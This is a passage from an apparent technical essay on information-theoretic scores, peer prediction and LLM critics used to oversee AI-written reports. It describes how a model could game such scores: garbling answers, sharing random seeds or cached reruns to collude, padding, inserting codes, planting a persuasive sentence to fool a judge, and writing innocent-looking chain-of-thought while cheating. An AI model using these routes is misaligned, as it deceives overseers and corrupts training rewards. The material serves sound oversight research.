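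The chi-squared version needs the anchor, one rerun, and a search that takes q/p runs on average. The average of q/p is 1 plus the chi-squared information, so the expected total number of runs is 3 plus the chi-squared information.

Suppose the rows of the two-by-two table represent whether a paper's main claim holds, and the model's answer depends on nothing else about the paper. The model is then right 80% of the time. The Shannon version takes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 reports on average, and the chi-squared version takes 3.36.

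These numbers are low only when there is little information to measure. Shannon information cannot exceed ln m with m classes, so I nats require at least e^I classes, and the Shannon version needs at least e^I fresh runs on average. The chi-squared version has the same lower bound, because one plus the chi-squared information is also at least e^I. At 10 nats, a single payment takes more than 22,000 runs on average, and at 20 nats it takes at least 485 million. The determinant has the same problem, since its minimum of 2n tasks is at least 2e^I.

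If the overseer stops the search early, the payment is no longer unbiased, and its maximum again grows only logarithmically with the number of runs. With at most 10,000 fresh runs, the Shannon payment cannot exceed H(9,999), or about 9.8 nats.

A critic can need fewer reports if it ignores differences that carry no information about the task. Suppose a report consists of a correct yes/no answer and one of two phrasings, chosen at random. A critic that requires reports to be identical distinguishes four classes, and the Shannon version takes seven reports on average. A critic that ignores the phrasing needs only four reports on average and loses no information about the task. With a million possible phrasings, the first critic would need about three million reports, while the second would still need four.

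### Noise in a single payment

The table compares the unbiased scores on the two-by-two example. For the replication loop, the rows again represent the truth.

| Score | True value | Average samples per payment | Standard deviation of one payment | Samples to put the average two standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant, four pairs | 0.36 | 4 pairs | 1.02 | 130 pairs |
| Quadratic rule | 0.18 | 2.68 pairs | 1.07 | 380 pairs |
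| Replication loop, chi-squared | 0.36 | 3.36 reports | 1.49 | 230 reports |
| Replication loop, Shannon | 0.193 nats | 5 reports | 1.13 | 690 reports |

Every standard deviation is several times the true value, so an audit based on a few payments would be unreliable.

Given the task and anchor, the Shannon payment's variance is at most π²/3, so its standard deviation is at most about 1.8. The chi-squared payment has no such limit. For a safety flag that a model raises consistently on one document in 1,000, the chi-squared information is 1, as before, and computing a payment takes only four reports. But the payment is nearly always zero and averages 999 on about one task in 1,000. Its standard deviation is about 45, so an overseer would need about 200,000 tasks to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

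### What the reruns must not share

The replication loop requires reruns that are independent once the task is given. Separate calls to a language model meet this requirement only if they share no random seed, cache or memory. Suppose a model answers yes or no by flipping a coin, and a cache returns the first answer whenever the overseer repeats a task. The reruns then always match, and the Shannon score averages 0.69 nats, the maximum for two classes, even though the answers contain no information about the task.

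The model must also behave the same way throughout the search. A model that remembers the anchor could avoid repeating it on fresh tasks, which would lengthen the search and raise the payment. Running each call without access to the others prevents this.

Even with independent reruns, a model can get the maximum score by answering from an irrelevant feature of the paper, such as whether its identification number is odd or even. In the earlier version of this example, both models had to adopt the same rule, but here one model can get the maximum alone.

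## When an approximate score still discourages manipulation

The data processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, but an overseer can only reward a model based on an estimate of it. The estimate may be too low for honest reports or too high for manipulated ones, and either error can let a model score higher by manipulating its reports. The model's average gain is at most the sum of these two errors, because garbling its reports can't raise the true information.

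### When the error is small for every manipulation

Xu and colleagues assume that the average score is within ε of the true information for every manipulation the overseer worries about, and also for unchanged reports. It follows that

manipulated score ≤ manipulated information + ε ≤ honest information + ε ≤ honest score + 2ε.

The middle step is the data processing inequality. No manipulation raises the score by more than 2ε on average, and any manipulation that destroys more than 2ε of information lowers it. For example, a model that flips a quarter of its answers might lower its TV information from 0.30 to 0.15. If ε is 0.05, its score falls by at least 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05.

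The assumption is hard to satisfy because manipulated reports may look nothing like the ones the overseer used to test the score. Suppose a language model rates how much two reviews share, on a scale from 0 to 1, and is accurate to within 0.05 on ordinary reviews. A review that adds the sentence "these two reviews clearly discuss the same paper" might get a rating near 1 whatever else it contains. Accuracy on ordinary reviews does not limit this gain. Xu and colleagues accept that ε may be large for unfamiliar inputs. Training makes the problem worse because it pushes the model being trained towards the reports that the score overestimates most.

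### When the score can only be too low

If the score is a true lower bound on the information, it never overshoots, and only its shortfall on honest reports matters. In *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, Robertson writes a critic's score as the true information minus the critic regret, which is never negative. Therefore

manipulated score ≤ manipulated information ≤ honest information = honest score + regret on honest reports.

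A manipulation can gain at most the critic's regret on honest reports, so the overseer doesn't need to know how the critic behaves on manipulated reports.

Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, had already proved that no combination of manipulation and critic can raise the average score above the TV information in the honest reports. Their proof treats the manipulation as part of the critic. If a model garbles its report before a TV critic scores it, the score is the same as if the model had reported honestly and the critic had garbled the report before scoring it. A critic that garbles first is still a critic of the honest reports, so its average score cannot exceed their TV information.

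Even a critic that is very easy to fool can therefore still discourage manipulation. If a sentence in a report makes it label every pair "matched", that includes all the shuffled pairs, so its advantage is zero.

Suppose a total variation (TV) critic gives honest reports a score of 0.75, and their true TV information is close to 1. No manipulation can gain more than 0.25, because no TV score exceeds 1. A tighter limit requires an upper bound on the information in honest reports, which samples of open-ended text cannot provide. If the reports are answers from a short fixed list, the overseer can estimate their TV information directly. If it is 0.30 and the critic scores them 0.27, a manipulation can gain at most 0.03. Sorting long reports into a few categories doesn't limit the gain in the same way, because a model could move information from the rest of the text into the category.

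For InfoNCE, the regret can be so large that the bound is useless. With 16 candidates, the score cannot exceed ln 16, or about 2.8 nats. If honest reports share 50 nats, the regret is at least 47 nats, so the bound doesn't rule out any gain possible under the cap. Because of the cap, a model can also destroy most of the information in its reports and lose almost none of its score. If its reports keep only 6 of the 50 nats, enough to identify one of about 400 equally likely answers, the best critic still scores about 2.75 nats.

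TV information has the same weakness near the top of its scale, where that loss of 44 nats lowers it only from almost 1 to 0.9975. Limiting the gain from manipulation does not ensure that reports stay informative.

### A critic that rewards a garbling

A fixed critic with some regret can reward a model for destroying information. Suppose two models grade papers, with these joint probabilities:

| | B: reject | B: borderline | B: accept |
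|---|---|---|---|
| A: reject | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| A: borderline | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| A: accept | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The critic labels a pair "matched" when the two grades agree. With honest reports, the grades agree in 52% of matched pairs and 36% of shuffled pairs, so the score is 0.16. If model A instead reports "accept" whenever it finds a paper borderline, the grades agree in 62% of matched pairs and 40% of shuffled pairs, and the score rises to 0.22.

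The TV information has meanwhile fallen from 0.26 to 0.24. The manipulation raises the score because B accepts 60% of the papers that A grades as borderline and grades only 10% of them as borderline. The agreement critic counts a borderline grade and an acceptance as a mismatch, although this combination is a sign of a matched pair. The critic's regret on honest reports is 0.10, so the gain of 0.06 is within the limit.

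Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) showed in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that rewarding agreement is safe if seeing one answer always makes a peer less likely to give each of the other answers. Peer grades on a large online course platform did not meet this condition.

Their alternative, correlated agreement, labels a pair of answers "matched" if that combination is more common in matched pairs than in shuffled ones. In the example, the combinations labeled "matched" are reject–reject, accept–accept, borderline–accept and accept–borderline. This labeling rule is the best possible TV critic. It gives honest reports the full 0.26, so its regret is zero and no garbling can raise the score. Reporting borderline papers as "accept" now lowers the score to 0.24.

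Even with the best TV critic, some garblings don't lower the score. In an example from Schoenebeck and Yu, two reviewers grade papers as "reject", "neutral" or "accept", and a neutral grade from one gives no information about the other's grade. If one reviewer reports "accept" instead of "neutral", the TV information stays at 0.08, while the Shannon information falls from 0.020 to 0.017 nats. Schoenebeck and Yu therefore need a strictly convex f, such as the one for KL, to prove that honest reporting scores strictly higher than any strategy except consistent relabelling. This stronger result also requires that the set of answers is finite and that each answer implies different probabilities for the peer's answer.

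### Scores that can overshoot

The difference of entropies is not a lower bound, so the regret argument does not apply to it. Suppose an overseer scores model A by how much its review helps a language model predict another reviewer's review of the same paper. Suppose also, as in the earlier boilerplate example, that the other reviewers all follow an unusual template that adds 50 nats to the language model's loss. If A submits the blank template for every paper, its score can reach 50 nats, even though the template contains no information about any paper. An honest review in A's own words that improves the prediction by 30 nats would score lower.

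Calculating the information from a tally of reports has the same problem. In the earlier yes/no example, the TV information was 0.30. Suppose model A adds a new random number to every answer, so that no report occurs twice. Each of A's reports then seems to predict B's answer perfectly. If B says yes half the time, the estimate is 0.50, no matter how many tasks the overseer tallies.

Schoenebeck and Yu avoid this by using the tally only to build a critic, which they apply to new tasks. On average, the new score cannot exceed the true information. In this example the new score is zero, because the critic was built without the new random numbers. Coin-flipping no longer helps, because reports that contain no information score at most zero on average with any critic built from other tasks.

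Among the other variational methods, SMILE and the small-sample DV estimate can also exceed the true value. The NWJ estimate with a fixed critic cannot exceed it on average, but a model could receive inflated rewards for thousands of training steps before the estimate produces one of its rare, very large penalties.

### Sampling error and fresh shuffled pairs

The regret bound limits the average score, but an overseer sees only an estimate. The score from a fixed total variation (TV) critic is unbiased, so the bound holds for the average training reward.

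In an audit, the overseer has to allow for error in both the honest score and the manipulated one. With 1,476 pairs of each kind for each score, the observed gain is at most the regret plus 0.10, with 95% confidence, which allows 0.05 for each score. If someone tries 1,000 manipulations and submits the one with the highest observed score, the allowance for the manipulated score rises to about 0.085 and the total to about 0.135.

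The overseer also has to draw new shuffled pairs from the manipulated reports. Suppose two models each say yes to 80% of papers, and their answers agree in 76% of matched pairs and 68% of shuffled pairs. An agreement critic gives them a score of 0.08. If one model then says yes to everything, the answers agree in 80% of matched pairs. An overseer who still subtracts the old 68% would get a score of 0.12. New shuffled pairs also agree 80% of the time, so using them gives a score of zero.

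Xu and colleagues have a critic compare each report with a reference on the same source and with a reference on an unrelated source. The report's score is the difference between the two results. If the model makes its report more generic to match more references, it tends to raise both results.

### Fixed and retrained critics

An overseer can choose a critic once, using reports it believes are honest, or retrain the critic on the models' current reports. Robertson compares the two using correlated agreement as the fixed critic and Schoenebeck and Yu's method as the retrained one. In the example, two models observe the same fair coin flip and report it, so an agreement critic has an advantage of 0.5. If one model starts reporting the opposite, the fixed critic's advantage falls to −0.5. A retrained critic learns that disagreement now indicates a matched pair, so its advantage stays at 0.5.

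A fixed critic can penalise consistent lying, which a scheme cannot do without prior knowledge of how the answers are distributed. But the critic also penalises harmless changes in vocabulary or format, and its regret may become high as honest reports change.

Retraining gives the models a chance to corrupt the critic, because they supply its training data. Schoenebeck and Yu show that this cannot raise the models' score above the honest information, because their upper limit on the score holds for every critic. They divide the tasks in two, train the critic on one part and score the models on the other. If the critic trained on honest reports has a regret of at most ε, no manipulation gains more than ε on average, even if it ruins the critic's training.

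However, retraining can make a manipulation persist. In the grading example, suppose model A has been reporting borderline papers as "accept", and the overseer has retrained the critic on these reports. The score is now 0.24. If A returns to honest grading, the score first falls to 0.22, because the critic was retrained on reports that never used "borderline". It rises to 0.26 only after the critic is retrained again. A training process that follows immediate rewards might therefore never return A to honest grading.

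The number of tasks needed to train the critic depends on the reports. For k possible answers, Schoenebeck and Yu prove that a number of tasks on the order of

c² · max(k², ln(1/δ)) / (α⁴ε²)

is enough for a regret of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Here c is ½ for total variation, and every combination of answers must have a probability of either zero or more than 2α.

The smallest probability in the grading table is 0.02, so α is just under 0.01. For ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 90 billion tasks, leaving out constant factors. A TV critic needs far fewer, because it only has to classify each combination as more common in matched or shuffled pairs. About 360 pairs are enough to put the difference between each combination's two frequencies at least two standard errors from zero. Mislabelling a combination also lowers the score by only this difference, which is 0.02 for the three least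 certain combinations.

Schoenebeck and Yu also cover continuous reports, such as two drivers' commuting times on the same route. If the ideal critic belongs to a known family of limited complexity, the number of tasks needed grows only as ln(1/δ)/ε², with constants that depend on the family. This theorem requires a smooth, strictly convex f, which excludes total variation. For commuting times that follow a bell curve, the ideal KL critic is a quadratic function of the two times. Nobody knows a comparably simple family for text, and Schoenebeck and Yu leave guarantees for neural network critics to future work.

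### What the post-processing assumption leaves out

These limits all assume that each model bases each report on its own observation of a single task, using the same rule every time. They still hold if both models misreport at once, as long as the models do so independently.

A model that sees a whole batch of tasks can violate this assumption. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* distinguishes strategies that treat each task alone from those that use all tasks jointly, a difference that matters even for the best TV critic. Suppose model A in the grading example sees ten papers together and finds nine acceptable and one borderline. To form shuffled pairs, the overseer combines A's grade for the borderline paper with B's grades for the other nine.

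B rejects the borderline paper with probability 0.30 and each of the others with probability 0.15. If A reports "reject", its expected score on this paper is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. The honest grade, "accept", earns only 0.05, because B accepts the borderline paper with probability 0.60 and the others with probability 0.55. The overseer can prevent this manipulation by taking the unrelated reports from papers that A never sees.

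Robertson and Koyejo also exclude "shared coins", which are random choices that two models share. Suppose two copies of a model use the same random seed for each paper, so both add the same random four-digit number to their reviews. A critic that compares these numbers would score 0.9999, even if the reviews contain nothing else. Running the copies with separate seeds prevents this.

Models can also collude without sharing randomness by basing their reports on something easier than the intended task, such as the paper's identification number in the earlier example. Schoenebeck and Yu mention graders who check only an essay's grammar and might agree with each other more than graders who assess its argument. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proposal to check a random fraction of reports against the truth, which requires that the overseer can verify some answers.

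Padding a report with unnecessary source details is a different problem. For a model that has read a whole paper, a short review is a garbling of what it read, and a longer review that copies in every table and author name preserves more of the information. The data processing inequality implies that neither review can share more information with a peer's review than the full paper does, but it doesn't imply that the useful review will score higher than the padded one. Copying out the whole paper would maximise the true mutual information. Robertson and Koyejo suggest task-specific constraints, better critics or additional quality controls. A length limit would be one such constraint, although a model could still fill the allowed space with whatever best identifies the source.

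## Testing information scores on text

How much a model can gain by manipulating its reports depends on how well the critic handles honest ones, and for text only experiments can show this. Robertson and Koyejo created a test in which they knew which reports were honest because they had written the prompts. They used ten collections of documents: two of German sentences to translate, seven of texts to summarise, and one of 100 machine-learning papers to review. For each document, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote about 30 reports under different prompts. Some prompts asked for accuracy or an unusual style, which the researchers counted as good faith. Others asked the model to distort the content or make little effort, which they counted as problematic.

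Robertson and Koyejo compared three information scores:

- **TV score.** GPT-4o-mini acts as the critic. It reads two reports, looks for shared details that would be unlikely if the sources differed, and rates the evidence of a common source as significant, little or none.
- **Difference of entropies.** Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, supplies the log-probabilities.
- **Generative peer prediction (GPPM).** This is the log-probability of each report given the other, summed over both directions. It leaves out how likely each report is on its own.

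As a baseline, GPT-4o-mini also judged which of two reports was better, with or without seeing the source document.

### Separating honest from problematic reports

Each effect size in the table is the difference between the average scores of good-faith and problematic reports, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The compression ratio is the source's length divided by the report's length.

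| Task | Compression | Difference of entropies | GPPM | TV score | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, WMT14 | 1.1 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 3.32 | – | – |
| Translation, books | 1.3 | 1.63 | 2.19 | 1.97 | 2.62 | 0.28 |
| Dialogues | 4.8 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 6.14 | 2.70 | 0.54 |
| Medical papers | 6.7 | 2.01 | 3.19 | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 |
| News, several articles | 9.0 | 1.53 | 2.70 | 6.55 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
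| Legislation | 9.3 | 2.24 | 3.59 | 5.91 | 4.24 | 0.16 |
| News, CNN and Daily Mail | 13.8 | 2.06 | 3.42 | 5.87 | 3.55 | 0.73 |
| Reddit posts | 16.1 | 2.52 | 3.76 | 7.24 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
| News, one-sentence summaries | 18.5 | 1.89 | 2.85 | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 |
| Peer review | 20.2 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 |

Robertson and Koyejo report averages of 5.20 for the TV score, 1.87 for the difference of entropies and 2.70 for GPPM, although the values in the GPPM column average 2.57. In the final version, published in 2026, the corresponding columns average 5.31, 1.97 and 2.42. All three scores exceeded 0.5 on every task, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration.

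We can learn little about single reports from these effect sizes. The final version also gives the AUC, the probability that a random good-faith report scores higher than a random problematic one, with 0.5 meaning chance. For peer reviews, the TV score's AUC was only 0.544. If scores followed bell curves, an effect size of 1.82 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.90, so the two numbers can't have been calculated from the same scores. The effect sizes were almost certainly calculated from averages over many comparisons. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, for example, faithful summaries averaged 0.70 and summaries with altered facts averaged 0.37. Single ratings on a three-level scale vary too much for a gap that small to produce an effect size near 6.

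An overseer could therefore use the TV score to compare strategies over hundreds of documents, but it is poorly suited to flagging a single dishonest review. Even when Robertson averaged each strategy's scores over up to 100 papers, the AUC for separating faithful from problematic peer reviewers was only 0.646, compared with 0.967 for summaries of medical papers.

The labels may be part of the difficulty. The experiment counts reviewers as good faith when they are told to be excessively positive and gloss over limitations, and as problematic when they are told to be condescending. Both kinds of review can contain plenty of information about the paper.

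The scores also do little to detect falsehoods that a model adds to accurate content. Summaries that hinted at invented conspiracies still made it easy for a reader to tell which article they were about, and they averaged 0.623 on the TV score, nearly the same as the 0.636 for human-written summaries.

The judge did worse on this example. Without the source, it gave the conspiracy summaries 0.777 and the human-written ones 0.117. With the source, the scores were still 0.703 and 0.234. But the judge gave its highest ratings to faithful summaries by GPT-4o-mini, so fabrication alone doesn't explain its ratings. The human summaries averaged 43 words and the faithful machine summaries 106, which may explain some of the difference. On medical papers and translated books, the judge with access to the source separated the groups better than the TV score did.

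One registered prediction failed. Robertson and Koyejo had expected the scores to separate the groups less well as compression increased. The data didn't fit a straight line, so they fitted a curve, which peaked at a compression ratio of about 10 to 1. The curve is based on ten tasks, and compression is hard to separate from the type of task because the two tasks with the lowest ratios are both translation and the one with the highest is peer review. Across the seven summarisation tasks, the TV score's effect size ranges from 5.87 to 7.24, with no clear peak.

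### Whether theory predicted the effect of surface changes

Robertson and Koyejo then altered the summaries of Reddit posts in four ways: they switched the case of letters, standardised the format, added constant padding, and inserted markers. Item-level AUC for the TV score stayed between 0.707 and 0.759. The table shows the average change in the information scores across the four alterations.

| Score | Original effect size | Average change in score | Average loss of effect size | Remaining effect size |
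|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV score | 7.24 | +7% | 1.48 | 5.8 |
| GPPM | 3.76 | +32% | 0.19 | 3.6 |
| Difference of entropies | 2.52 | +21% | 2.06 | 0.5 |

Robertson and Koyejo read this as confirming their theorem on sample limits, because the bounded TV score lost a smaller share of its effect size than the unbounded difference of entropies. But GPPM, a sum of log-probabilities with no lower limit, lost the smallest share of all, which contradicts that reading. The first version of the paper nevertheless lists GPPM among the bounded measures.

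GPPM is also closely related to KL. *Measuring Information with LLMs*, a set of slides by Robertson, defines GPPM in one direction only, as the log-probability of a peer's report given the report under evaluation. Unlike the difference of entropies, GPPM leaves out the log-probability of the peer's report on its own. That term is the same for any two reports compared with the same peer report, so GPPM ranks them exactly as the difference of entropies would in that direction.

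The theorem also limits only how high a guaranteed lower bound can go, so it doesn't predict how well an average score separates two groups after someone reformats the text. The experiment changed the model along with the divergence, since GPT-4o-mini produced the TV score and Llama produced the other two. The TV score remained the best at separating the groups, but the experiment can't show that boundedness was the reason.

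Every alteration raised the TV score, by 3% to 11%. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the critic's regret allows such gains, but it means that a model could have raised its score by reformatting its summaries.

The largest rise came from the inserted markers, where the inequality may not apply. Robertson and Koyejo describe the markers as context-dependent hashes, which are short codes computed from a text, but they don't define the context, so it's unclear which text they used. If they computed the codes from the Reddit post, every summary of that post would carry the same code. The code would then identify matched pairs and add real shared information, like the identification numbers in the earlier example. Codes computed only from each summary's own words would add no shared information.

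The judge's most dramatic result looks large mostly because it is a percentage of a small starting value. Without the source, the judge's effect size fell by 2,157% when the letters changed case, from 0.05 to about −1. That is a serious failure, but the TV score lost more under the same alteration, about 2.2.

### Four choices in building a score

Xu and colleagues separate some of these influences by breaking a score into four choices:

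1. The divergence, either KL or total variation.
2. The estimator, which either calculates the ratio t directly or uses a critic in a variational bound.
3. The unit of text: tokens, single statements or the whole report.
4. The source of predictions, either a language model's token probabilities or a prompted model's answers.

Token probabilities only work with tokens, and prompted answers only work with statements or whole reports. This leaves three combinations, each of which can use either of two divergences and either of two estimators, for a total of 12 scores.

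One of the 12 is GEM, which *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2025) introduced for tasks such as peer review. It combines KL, direct estimation and token probabilities, so it is another version of the difference of entropies. Xu and colleagues used a second model to put the reports into a uniform style, so that stylistic similarity would not raise the score, and then computed GEM with Llama 3.1 8B.

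Robertson and Koyejo's TV score uses total variation, a critic and whole reports. Xu and colleagues' statement-level TV score changes only the unit of text, from whole reports to single claims. A language model splits the reference report into claims, and the critic decides which of them the candidate report supports. The score is the share of claims the candidate supports in a reference on the same source, minus the share it supports in references on other sources. If a review supports eight of ten claims in a review of the same source, and on average one in 20 claims in reviews of other sources, it scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

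On average, this score is still a lower bound on the TV information, because it is equivalent to using a critic whose output can fall between "matched" and "shuffled". But it only measures whether the candidate covers the reference's claims. A candidate can add any number of false claims without losing points, as long as the critic still counts the true ones as supported.

Xu and colleagues tested the scores on seven datasets: three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. Four include numerical human ratings. The first four columns of numbers show the rank correlation with those ratings, and the last two show the results of the tests described below.

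| Score | Peer grading, set 1 | Peer grading, set 2 | News summaries | Medical answers | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations rewarded (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| TV, whole report | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| TV, statements | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
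| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: GPT-5 mini | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |

The judges generally agree best with people, so a developer who chose a score by that agreement alone would choose one that a model can easily manipulate.

The correlations don't show that total variation (TV) is generally the better divergence. With whole reports and the same critic model, a variational KL score had a correlation of 0.42 on the second peer-grading set, compared with 0.04 for the TV score. The TV score did better on the first set and on news summaries. Xu and colleagues ran the other tests on only one score from each of the three combinations, and GEM was the only one of these based on KL. GEM differs from the TV scores in all four choices, so any of them could have caused its seven failures.

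### Degradation and manipulation tests

A good score should fall when a degradation removes information from a text. Xu and colleagues tested this by deleting every other sentence, having a model guess what belonged in the gaps, compressing reports to about a tenth of their length, reversing their verdicts, replacing them with reports on other sources, or rewriting them from only an abstract or opening paragraph.

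A manipulation is a change meant to raise the score without adding information, and a good score should not rise in response. The manipulated reports here were rephrased versions of the originals, versions with meaningless filler, and versions whose opinions a model had made more positive, negative, neutral or extreme.

The whole-report TV score missed 15 of the 37 degradations because its question is often too easy. On conference reviews, replacing a report with one about a different paper lowered the score by nine standard deviations. Compressing the report to a tenth of its length changed the score by only 0.01, since even a very short review usually makes it clear which paper it is about. On medical answers, compression raised the score by 0.34 standard deviations.

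Splitting the reference into statements makes the critic's task usefully harder, because a shorter report supports fewer statements. In the first peer-grading set, compression lowered the statement-level score by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for the whole-report score. The statement-level score's only three failures were on reports rewritten from limited context. Two of these were on question-answering datasets, where the limited context was just the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the new answers, and some may have been as informative as the originals, so a score that didn't fall may have been correct.

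The judges sometimes strongly preferred such rewritten reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the rewritten medical answers 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals, and GPT-5 mini scored them 1.01 higher. If the new answers really were better, this isn't a failure either. The manipulations give clearer evidence. When a model made conference reviews vague and noncommittal, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them 0.59 standard deviations higher as a judge. When it served as the critic instead, the statement-level TV score fell by 0.19, so the result depends on what the model is asked as well as which model is used.

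### What passing a manipulation test means

A score passes a manipulation test if manipulation doesn't increase it by a statistically significant amount, usually on about 200 reports. A noisy or insensitive score can therefore pass even when manipulation helps. A score that always returned 0.5 would pass all 30 manipulation tests and miss all 37 degradations. Random numbers would fail only one or two of the manipulation tests.

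Adding filler to reports in the first peer-grading set shows the problem. The table gives the change in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Score | Change after adding filler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | +0.06 ± 0.05 | fails |
| TV, statements | +0.05 ± 0.06 | passes |
| TV, whole report | +0.05 ± 0.14 | passes |

The three estimates are nearly the same, and GEM fails only because its measurements are more precise. The whole-report score would have had to rise by about 0.12 to fail. If filler truly raised it by 0.06, this test would have detected the rise only about one time in five.

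However, noise doesn't explain the judges' worst results. A rise of 0.59 would have been a clear failure for any of the three information scores. The tests therefore support the claim that these manipulations don't produce large gains in information scores, but they don't rule out small gains. The statement-level and whole-report results were both zero, but the statement-level result is more convincing because the statement-level score detected 34 of the 37 degradations.

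When a call to the model that altered the reports failed, the program kept the original text, which weakens both kinds of test. These unchanged reports make manipulations seem less effective and degradations harder to detect.

The more serious limitation is that both studies used fixed alterations, with no adversary searching for wording that would raise a particular score. The choice of alteration can matter, as it did for GEM. In GEM's original tests, rephrasing conference reviews did not raise the score significantly. When Xu and colleagues let the model reorganise each review as well as improve the language, GEM rose by 0.07 ± 0.05 standard deviations. This small gain came from a slightly freer prompt, without any search.

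Xu and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could add invented findings to an otherwise intact report. A statement-level score probably wouldn't penalise these much, and Robertson and Koyejo's conspiracy summaries suggest that a whole-report score wouldn't either.

### Comparing fewer pairs

Comparing every pair of models' reports takes much more computation as models are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. With 30 models, there are 435 pairs for each document.

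Robertson reduces this with an item response model, a method from educational testing that relies on the additive pattern described earlier (ability minus difficulty). For 30 models and 200 documents, 229 independent parameters describe all 6,000 scores, so an overseer can estimate the parameters from some of the scores and predict the rest.

With K models and J documents, Robertson samples about C·(K + J)·ln(K + J) scores and includes every model and document at least three times. Setting C to 1.6 gives about 2,000 scores, a third of the total. The typical prediction error on unseen scores was 0.117, while training on 80% of all scores gave 0.111.

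The saving in critic calls may be less than threefold, because each score is an average over comparisons with the 29 other models. If the overseer scores ten of 30 models on a document and compares each with all the others, it needs 245 of the 435 possible pairs, which saves only 44% of the calls. Comparing the ten only with each other takes 45 pairs, but each score is then noisier and depends on which other models were drawn.

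The method also assumes that the difference between two models is about the same on every document. An overseer can check this by measuring how much the difference changes between two documents. Robertson recommends sparse sampling only if the median change is below 0.2, and found medians of 0.08 to 0.15 on three tasks. But in one out of 20 cases, the change was about 0.5 or more. A model that reports honestly on most topics and misleads on a few would produce large changes like these, and an overseer who samples a third of the scores could easily miss them.

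### Checks and sample sizes

An overseer should ask for evidence that any gain from manipulation is small, which is a stricter standard than finding no significant gain. The upper confidence limit on the gain has to fall below a chosen margin m. If s is the standard deviation of the change in score from one report to the next, the number of reports needed is about

8.6 · s²/m².

This gives 95% confidence, and a 90% chance of passing if the manipulation has no effect. The same formula gives the number of reports needed for a 90% chance of detecting a true fall of m. If each test used 200 reports, the confidence intervals that Xu and colleagues report for the first peer-grading set imply values of s that give the following sample sizes.

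| Check | GEM | TV, statements | TV, whole report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fall of 0.2 standard deviations after deleting every other sentence | 90 reports | 135 reports | 285 reports |
| Show that filler raises the score by less than 0.1 standard deviations | 110 reports | 160 reports | 870 reports |
| Show that filler raises the score by less than 0.05 standard deviations | 450 reports | 640 reports | 3,500 reports |

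To make the claim for 12 manipulations at once, the overseer needs about 1.8 times as many reports for each. These values of s vary between datasets and alterations, so the overseer should replace them with estimates from a pilot on its own documents.

Four further checks cover weaknesses that these tests miss:

- **Basic accuracy.** For a critic that answers yes or no, 1,476 matched and 1,476 shuffled pairs measure its advantage to within 0.05, as calculated earlier.
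- **Shared identifiers.** The overseer adds the same code to both reports in a shuffled pair and checks whether the critic now calls the pair matched. About 150 pairs with the code and 150 without are enough to detect a rise in such errors from 5% to 15%.
- **Invented content.** The overseer adds specific false claims to intact reports and checks whether the score falls. The sample sizes for sentence deletion are a reasonable starting point. If the score doesn't fall, the overseer needs a separate check for accuracy.
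- **Agreement with people.** About 210 rated reports are enough to tell a correlation of 0.2 from zero. Separating two scores with correlations of 0.2 and 0.3 takes about 1,500 reports for each score if they are tested on separate sets.

The overseer should also have an attacker search for manipulations, with access to the score and as many attempts as a model would get in practice. The attacker can reuse one set of documents throughout the search. The overseer then tests the best manipulation on new documents, using the sample sizes for filler as a first estimate of how many it needs. Because the search didn't use these documents, the result needs no correction for the number of attempts. However, it gives an upper bound on the gain from that manipulation only, and a stronger attacker may find a better one.

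## Using estimated information as a training reward

Small systematic errors in a score matter much more in training than in testing. An overseer tests a score on a fixed set of reports, while training recomputes it at every step from a few new samples and changes the model to raise it. Suppose a stock phrase raises a score by 0.05, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. A test on 200 reports with the phrase and 200 without it has a standard error of 0.1 and would usually miss the effect. A training run that samples 50,000 of each has a standard error of about 0.006, so the phrase is likely to become more common.

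### A reward computed from 16 rollouts

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving an output. A second model can monitor this reasoning for signs of cheating. But a model trained to satisfy the monitor can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tried to prevent this by rewarding information between a model's reasoning and its output.

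They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each response, or rollout, consists of reasoning and an output. The information reward uses the same group:

1. Sample 16 rollouts for one prompt.
2. For each output, compute the probability that the model gives it after its own reasoning.
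3. Compute the probability of the same output after each of the 16 pieces of reasoning, and average them.
4. Divide the first probability by the average and take the logarithm.

An appendix shows that this is the InfoNCE bound, with the model's own log-probabilities as the critic. Because the average includes the output's own reasoning, no rollout can score above ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The appendix also states that the score's variance falls in proportion to 1/K for a group of K rollouts. This can only apply to the error from sampling the other reasoning, because some outputs depend on their reasoning more than others, and single rewards would therefore still vary even with an unlimited group.

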